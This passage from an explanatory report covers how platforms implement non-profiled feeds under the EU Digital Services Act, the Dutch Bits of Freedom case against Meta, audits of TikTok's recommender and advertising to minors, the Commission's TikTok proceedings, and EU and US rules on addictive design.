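Platforms have implemented the article differently. Instagram users who turn personalisation off see the newest posts first, while TikTok's non-personalised feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. YouTube has no single switch, so users have to turn off or delete their watch history, search history and Google activity separately. EY accepted this as compliance. Users who delete their watch history also can't use it to find a video they saw last week.

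The European Commission, which enforces these rules, apparently didn't know how many people used the option. In August 2025 it was looking for a contractor to study how often people switched to feeds not based on profiling or used other controls. The experiment on X described earlier gives a hint, since about a quarter of its American participants were already using the chronological feed. But X shows its two feeds as neighbouring tabs, and people are less likely to find a setting buried in a menu.

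Companies have a reason to bury it, because people spent less time on Facebook with a newest-first feed in the 2020 election experiment.

### The Dutch case against Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, describes how Meta hid the non-profiled feed behind a logo. People who found it lost direct access to their messages. The apps also went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section, such as Reels, the short-video section.

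Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms with several ranking options to let people select and change their preferred one at any time, but it doesn't explicitly say that the choice must last. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the District Court of Amsterdam reasoned in its ruling against Meta on 2 October 2025 that choosing a non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, and that moving to another part of the app isn't a decision to undo it. The court held that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, contrary to the DSA's rule against manipulative interfaces.

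The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and the option easy to find. If Meta missed the deadline, it would have to pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the order covered only users in the Netherlands.

Meta argued that such radical changes would take at least six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of 2025, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

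The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders in March and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, so the daily payments could continue for 100 days instead of 50. Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the DSA, although it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in separate proceedings. The judges therefore didn't review the first court's reading of the law. They also didn't decide whether Meta could remove functions for people who chose the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no formal claim about this.

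Bits of Freedom then spent months checking whether Meta was complying. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different designs to different groups of users, so a tester who saw an unexpected screen couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the orders. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, concludes that Meta now appears to comply with all the orders. This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from Meta's opponent in the case.

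Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri expects that if Meta wins, Dutch users could again get the same feed as the rest of the EU.

### Equal options and no hidden profiling

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has since published EU-wide advice. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September 2026, platforms should present profiled and non-profiled options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and honour their choice. While the non-profiled option is on, a platform should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user.

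Suppose a man turns profiling off during his divorce, watches videos about custody and loneliness for a month, and then turns it back on. If the platform had kept profiling him in the background, his personalised feed would reflect that month. Under the guidelines, the feed should instead be based on his earlier profile. A draft by the EDPB (2025) specifically ruled out profiling people in case they later switch back, even for someone who changes feeds several times a day.

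According to a report on the public consultation by the EDPB (2026), people using the non-profiled version should not be profiled "for the purpose of recommendations". A platform may still be able to profile them for another purpose, such as advertising, if it has a separate legal basis.

The draft also said that platforms may use a profiled recommender only after the user has chosen it. This requirement would matter more than any improvement to the menus, because people who never open the settings would get a non-profiled feed.

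Meta objected to the draft, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation or bans profiling while the option is on. Article 38 of the DSA requires only that the option exist. The EDPB bases its stricter reading on the GDPR's general rules, including data protection by design and by default. The guidelines aren't binding law, so the courts may have to settle the disagreement.

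Since March 2022, China has had a broader rule than Article 38, one that isn't limited to very large platforms. Companies that recommend content by algorithm must let people switch the recommendations off or choose a version that doesn't target their personal characteristics. They must also let people delete the labels that the system uses to describe them. Yet when Xie and Qi list how their 12 interviewees responded to a repetitive feed, switching recommendations off isn't among the responses. The group is too small to show how many people in China use the switch, but someone who is bored with food and fashion probably wants better recommendations rather than none.

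### Ranking on the user's own device

People who switch profiling off avoid the risks of personalisation but also lose its benefits. Koene and colleagues proposed a two-layer architecture that would let people keep personalisation without giving the company a profile. In the first layer, the company produces unpersonalised results, and in the second, a program on the user's device ranks them.

In the invented news app, the newspaper's server would send every phone the same 300 stories, each with a description of its subject. The reader's phone would compare these descriptions with a profile that never leaves the phone, and put the 20 best matches at the top. It would then update the profile with the stories she opened, without sending that information to the newspaper.

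A thief who broke into the newspaper's server would find no profiles to use for the targeted fraud that Koene and colleagues warned about.

Her phone could still reveal what she reads if it requested the full text of each story from the server as she opened it. The phone can avoid this by downloading all the stories in advance. At 20 kilobytes each, 300 stories take up 6 megabytes. But 300 videos of 20 megabytes each would take up 6 gigabytes, so a video service would probably have to send each one on request, and those requests would reveal what she watched.

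The larger drawback is that the recommendations would be worse. A newspaper can send everyone all of the day's stories, but a video service can send only a tiny fraction of its catalogue. If one video in 10,000 would interest a bookbinder, a random selection of 300 would contain an average of 0.03 such videos, so the phone would usually have none to recommend. It could request videos about bookbinding, but that would reveal the interest. Collaborative filtering would also work less well, because the company would no longer have users' histories to compare.

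Keeping the profile private doesn't by itself give the user control of the ranking. If the company wrote the program on the phone, the program could still favour whatever kept her watching. The company could also fill the first layer with its most profitable items. Koene and colleagues intended the user to own or control the second layer, which would let her replace a program she didn't trust. They proposed the architecture but didn't build or test it. A company that earns its money from targeted advertising would have little reason to adopt it.

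Broadcasters have tried a related idea, the personal data store, which keeps someone's records from several companies in one place under that person's control. In 2019, the BBC presented a prototype box for the home that could combine data from services such as Netflix and Spotify without handing the raw records to the BBC. A broadcaster could use such a store to make good suggestions on a person's first visit. But the combined records would reveal more than any one company's log, so a data breach would do more harm.

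### Feeds run by other people

Another way to give users control is to separate the ranking from the company that runs the network. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, anyone with the technical skill can run a feed for others to use. When someone opens such a feed, Bluesky requests an ordered list of posts from the operator's server, then fetches and displays the posts. For example, a birdwatcher could run a feed of rare sightings, and thousands of people could use it without adjusting any settings.

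Ready-made feeds may suit people who can't describe what they want, since they can try several and keep the one they like. They still have to trust the feed's operator, who can see which accounts request the feed and could quietly promote a sponsor. But a user who becomes suspicious can switch to another feed without losing their account or followers, which someone who leaves Instagram can't do.

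Giving users this choice may also help a network in court. In 2026, the EU's Court of Justice set out a test for when a company is liable for content its algorithms spread. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) reports that a German court then named Bluesky and Mastodon, another social network, as positive examples that could keep their legal protection for hosting other people's posts. Hof says the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but thinks its reasoning about user control could be useful. If other courts adopted that reasoning, companies would have a legal incentive to let users choose who ranks the posts they see.

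## Can outsiders and regulators hold a recommender to account?

People who try two feeds can tell which one they prefer, but not what either one shows other people. To find out whether a service shows more dieting videos to teenagers than to adults, somebody has to compare many people's feeds. Academics, campaign groups and regulators all run such audits, and the EU has begun to use the results against TikTok.

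### Where the evidence comes from

The lonely 15-year-old in the earlier example saw more and more sad videos because she watched them to the end. To test whether a real service does this, researchers could create automated accounts, often called sockpuppets, that imitate users. One account would watch sad videos to the end and skip the rest, while a second, otherwise identical account would watch every video for the same length of time. Suppose that after a week, 30% of the videos shown to the first account are sad, compared with 8% for the second. If several more pairs of accounts give similar results, lingering on sad videos is the likely cause. But the test doesn't show how many real teenagers behave like the first account.

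Data from real users can help with that, such as the viewing histories that TikTok users donated to Vombatkere and colleagues. For example, researchers might find that 12 of 200 teenage volunteers had feeds in which at least 30% of the videos were sad. But they couldn't tell from the records what those 12 would have seen if they had behaved differently, and teenagers who volunteer may not be typical.

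Platforms hold the most complete data. Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest ones to give qualified researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts. Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for vetted status, which lets them request internal data to study risks to society. These requests can cover how a company tests its recommender, although the company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

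| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Whether a change in behaviour changes the feed | How many real users behave that way |
| Donated data | What volunteers saw and did | What they would have seen if they had behaved differently |
| Public platform data | Which posts exist and how far they spread | Why a particular person saw one |
| Internal platform data | How the system treated all its users, and what the company's experiments found | Anything the company didn't record or test |

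Access to public data is already in dispute. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on this point in October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Automated accounts also raise a legal question because they usually break a platform's terms of service.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

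Article 28 of the DSA bans platforms from using profiling to show advertisements to people they know, with reasonable certainty, to be minors. The ban covers only promotions that someone pays the platform to show. It therefore applies when a make-up company pays TikTok to promote a video, but not when the company pays a popular teenager to praise its lipstick, because TikTok receives nothing for that promotion.

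Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested what difference this makes. They created pairs of TikTok accounts, and each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. The accounts in a pair shared a gender, an apparent location in Germany and an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because the videos were too hard to classify. For an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, each account watched, liked and saved any video that matched its interest and skipped the others.

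The six accounts received 7,095 videos. A language model that can interpret images classified 1,346 of them as promotional, based on three frames from each video. Two of the researchers independently checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time.

| Promotional videos | Shown to the three minors | Matched the minor's interest | Shown to the three adults | Matched the adult's interest |
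|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone paid TikTok to show the video | 28 | 14% | 515 | 21% |
| Other promotion by a brand or creator | 237 | 92% | 566 | 80% |

The minors saw few paid advertisements, and most of these were unrelated to their interests. The other promotions matched their interests closely. For instance, 92% of those shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 6% of those shown to the other two minors. Only 14 of the 237 videos in this category had the label that TikTok tells creators to use. TikTok has to offer creators a way to declare promotions, but the researchers argue that the DSA doesn't directly oblige it to find and correct missing labels.

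Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled advertising. Their evidence is thin, because 21 of the 28 paid advertisements went to a single account and one account received none. Three of the seven advertisements shown to the gaming account were about gaming, which could be due to chance or profiling.

The finding about other promotions is much clearer, but it doesn't establish that TikTok targets minors with hidden advertising. An account that likes every beauty video will get more beauty videos, and some of them will be promotions even if the system can't distinguish promotions from other videos. The high figure for adults fits this explanation. For a teenager, though, the result may be much the same as if TikTok had targeted her, since she still gets a stream of unlabelled advertising that matches her interests.

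The researchers recommend that EU law define advertising by its commercial purpose, rather than by who gets the money, and extend the ban on profiling minors to match. They also want platforms to find and correct missing labels. If the feed's ordinary personalisation is targeting promotional videos at minors, a platform could comply with the wider ban only by identifying those videos and ranking them without using the minors' profiles.

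### Harmful videos in three countries

A larger audit compared what TikTok showed to people of different ages in different countries. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, created three accounts for each combination of stated age (13, 16, 19 or 40) and country (France, Italy or Sweden). In December 2025 and January 2026, the accounts only scrolled through the "For You" feed. In April, they scrolled, searched for words linked to harmful subjects, and scrolled again. The two stages produced 36,971 different videos.

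A language model classified a sample of these videos using categories based on TikTok's rules, including self-harm, hate speech, gambling and sexually suggestive content. TikTok allows some of this content for adults, so a video classified as "harmful" didn't necessarily break the rules. The table gives the percentage of videos classified as harmful when accounts only scrolled.

| Stated age | France | Italy | Sweden |
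|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

Italy had the highest rate at all four ages, mostly because of sexually suggestive videos. The difference doesn't seem to be caused by the model misclassifying Italian-language videos, because English-language videos shown to the Italian accounts also had a higher rate than those shown to the French or Swedish ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether Italian accounts saw more of this content because creators supplied more of it or because TikTok moderated it less.

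The model's classifications are a weak point. Native speakers classified 300 of the videos for comparison, and their agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the model and the native speakers had each called a third of the videos harmful, for example, they would have agreed on about 56% by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean they agreed on 74%. The model also refused to classify about 1% of the videos, often the most explicit ones. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, and small differences between countries or ages mean little.

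Searching greatly increased the share of harmful videos, from between 9% and 44% just before the search to between 35% and 56% in the results. Accounts with a stated age of 13 got about as many harmful results as adult accounts in the same country, including many videos of kinds that TikTok restricts to adults. Searches for terms such as "casino" or "blood" were likely to return harmful videos, but TikTok showed no visible warning and didn't block them. When the accounts went back to scrolling, the share of harmful videos returned to roughly its earlier level.

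Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, rather than amplification by the recommender, was the main route to harmful content in their audit. However, their accounts paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, so they gave TikTok almost no sign of interest. A teenager who watches sad videos to the end gives a much stronger signal. The audit therefore shows what TikTok recommends to someone who scrolls past everything, and can't show how much it adapts its recommendations when someone watches certain videos for longer.

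### Why audits go out of date

In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, mainly one by Boeker and Urman from more than three years before. They found that watching a video now affected the feed more than following an account did. The work was difficult because the published code for one study was incomplete and the link to another study's code no longer worked. One audit had also used accounts interested in a sports event that was long over. TikTok's web pages had changed since the original studies and changed again several times during the new one.

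TikTok banned five of the automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Poor-quality connections through other countries may have made the accounts look suspicious. Platforms have good reasons to ban fake accounts, since propagandists use them too, but the bans can also obstruct an audit unintentionally.

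The result can depend on how researchers measure similarity. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries by their hashtags. With a strict measure, American accounts were roughly a tenth as similar to accounts elsewhere as they were to each other. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag, and it put similarity at about 65% between American accounts and those elsewhere and 80–90% among American accounts. A reader could conclude from the first measure that location greatly changes the feed and from the second that it makes a modest difference.

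Even two accounts that behaved identically had an average similarity of only 10% on the strict measure, so comparing a single pair of accounts can easily mislead. Saffari and Pierri used three accounts per combination, which reduces this risk somewhat. Solarova and colleagues used only one minor account and one adult account for each interest, but their main difference, 92% against 6%, is probably too large to be ordinary variation.

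Both audits from 2026 also used TikTok's website instead of its phone app. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok and found that most likes and follows made on the website were missing from it, even for accounts that people operated by hand. Auditors who use the website may therefore learn little about how TikTok responds to likes in the app. Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeating audits regularly, so that a regulator who orders a change can check whether the feed has changed.

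### The duty to assess and reduce risks

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services themselves, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's mental well-being, and the assessment must cover how the recommender contributes to them. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing the ranking.

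*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed the risk of repetitive feeds in its 2025 assessment. The company acknowledged that repeatedly watching similar videos could harm people's well-being even if every video followed its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so readers can't tell how much repetitive feeds contributed to either rating.

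TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", meant to avoid a run of similar videos on certain themes. The company didn't disclose how many similar videos it tolerates. As evidence for the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals don't show whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its user controls, but not whether their feeds changed.

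A better test would compare users who have the safeguard with a random group who don't. If 6% of users without dispersion and 5% of users with it saw at least ten weight-loss videos in a hundred (again, invented figures), the safeguard would be having only a small effect.

TikTok has been able to make this kind of comparison. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had excluded about 10% of users from changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him, but it shows why a company needs a strong justification for withholding a safeguard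 from vulnerable users and should end the test as soon as the benefit is clear.

Independent auditors must check each year whether very large platforms meet their DSA duties. According to Solarova and colleagues, these auditors mostly use methods developed for financial reporting and IT controls. With these methods, an auditor can confirm that a company has a written procedure for dispersion, but only a test of the feed can show whether a teenager still gets one dieting video after another.

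### The case against TikTok

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the DSA in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These are formal accusations that the company can contest before any decision.

The first concerned addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission argued that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm users. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), the Commission reasoned that constantly "rewarding" people with new videos increases the urge to keep scrolling, which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

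TikTok called this "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

The July findings were about the safety of minors' accounts. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission objects that minors can make their accounts public, which may let anyone see their videos, including people without a TikTok account. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user. The Commission said this exposed children to cyberbullying, unwanted contact and predatory behaviour, according to ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026). TikTok responded more mildly this time, promising to review the findings and work constructively with the Commission, according to a Reuters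 report, *EU* (Foo, 2026).

The findings of 6 November deal most directly with the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a person interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission argues that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly or reduce it effectively.

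Officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and had studied some 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, to show that harmless-looking videos can do damage through repetition. Martin reports their conclusions about TikTok's safeguards: dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

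The officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This is plausible, since testing a feed's behaviour can show that it keeps repeating a subject without anyone seeing the code. The officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their systems to pass, but this also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok can examine the Commission's file, so it is better placed than the public to find mistakes.

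The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would be a drastic change if Mosnar and colleagues are right that watching affects the feed more than anything else a user does. It might help the lonely 15-year-old, who lingers on sad videos without asking for them. But if she also presses "like" on them, her feed could still fill with sad videos. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, adds that people sometimes like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it.

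TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The dispute may depend more on how carefully TikTok looked for the risk and dealt with it than on whether the feed harmed particular people, because Articles 34 and 35 require the company to do both. The weaknesses Isola found in TikTok's assessment support the Commission on this point, although the company may have left internal evidence out of the published version.

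TikTok can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which the German group estimates at about €10 billion. The group also criticises the Commission for leaving users exposed to the risks while the case continues, since the DSA allows interim measures when there is a danger of serious harm. By early November, after more than two and a half years, the Commission had not reached a final decision with consequences for TikTok. It has been investigating Instagram for similar effects since May 2024 but has not issued preliminary findings on them.

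### Proposed EU rules on addictive design

The Commission has also proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. But a company could give predicted engagement 99% of the weight in its ranking and a child's stated interests 1%, then argue that it no longer relied solely on engagement. The rule would change little unless the final law or its enforcers required platforms to give other signals substantial weight.

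The Digital Fairness Act is about consumers in general. Shortly before the Commission proposed it, Isola expected it to require companies to offer accessible and effective ways to disable features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. People would then have to find and use those controls, and many don't do that with existing settings.

"Addictive" is hard to define in law. A definition based on features is easy to check, but it would cover autoplay on a language course as well as on a feed of dieting clips. One based on compulsive use is closer to the harm, but regulators would have to distinguish compulsion from enthusiasm, and the viewing figures may look the same for both. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term.

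Lawmakers also need to know which measures work. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the business model behind addictive designs, the psychology that makes them effective, and the evidence on different policy measures. It identifies gaps and points of debate in that evidence.

### American laws on addictive feeds

In 2024, California and New York passed laws that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by whether it uses information about the user or their device to select or rank posts, with some exceptions. They would allow a newest-first feed of followed accounts, but a personalised feed of maths lessons could need a parent's consent.

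This avoids having to prove that a particular feed is harmful or compulsive, which the Commission has spent years trying to do with TikTok. But it treats all personalisation as a problem, and if a parent consents, the child gets the same feed as before. The DSA instead allows platforms to personalise minors' feeds but requires them to deal with the risks.

American laws also face a constitutional obstacle, because companies argue that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law on this basis. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand but blocked a separate rule about hiding the number of likes. The court held that NetChoice hadn't shown the feed restrictions to be unconstitutional in general, partly because whether a feed expresses a company's views depends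 on how its algorithm works. Individual companies could still challenge the law over their own feeds, but they might then have to explain in court what their ranking is designed to do.
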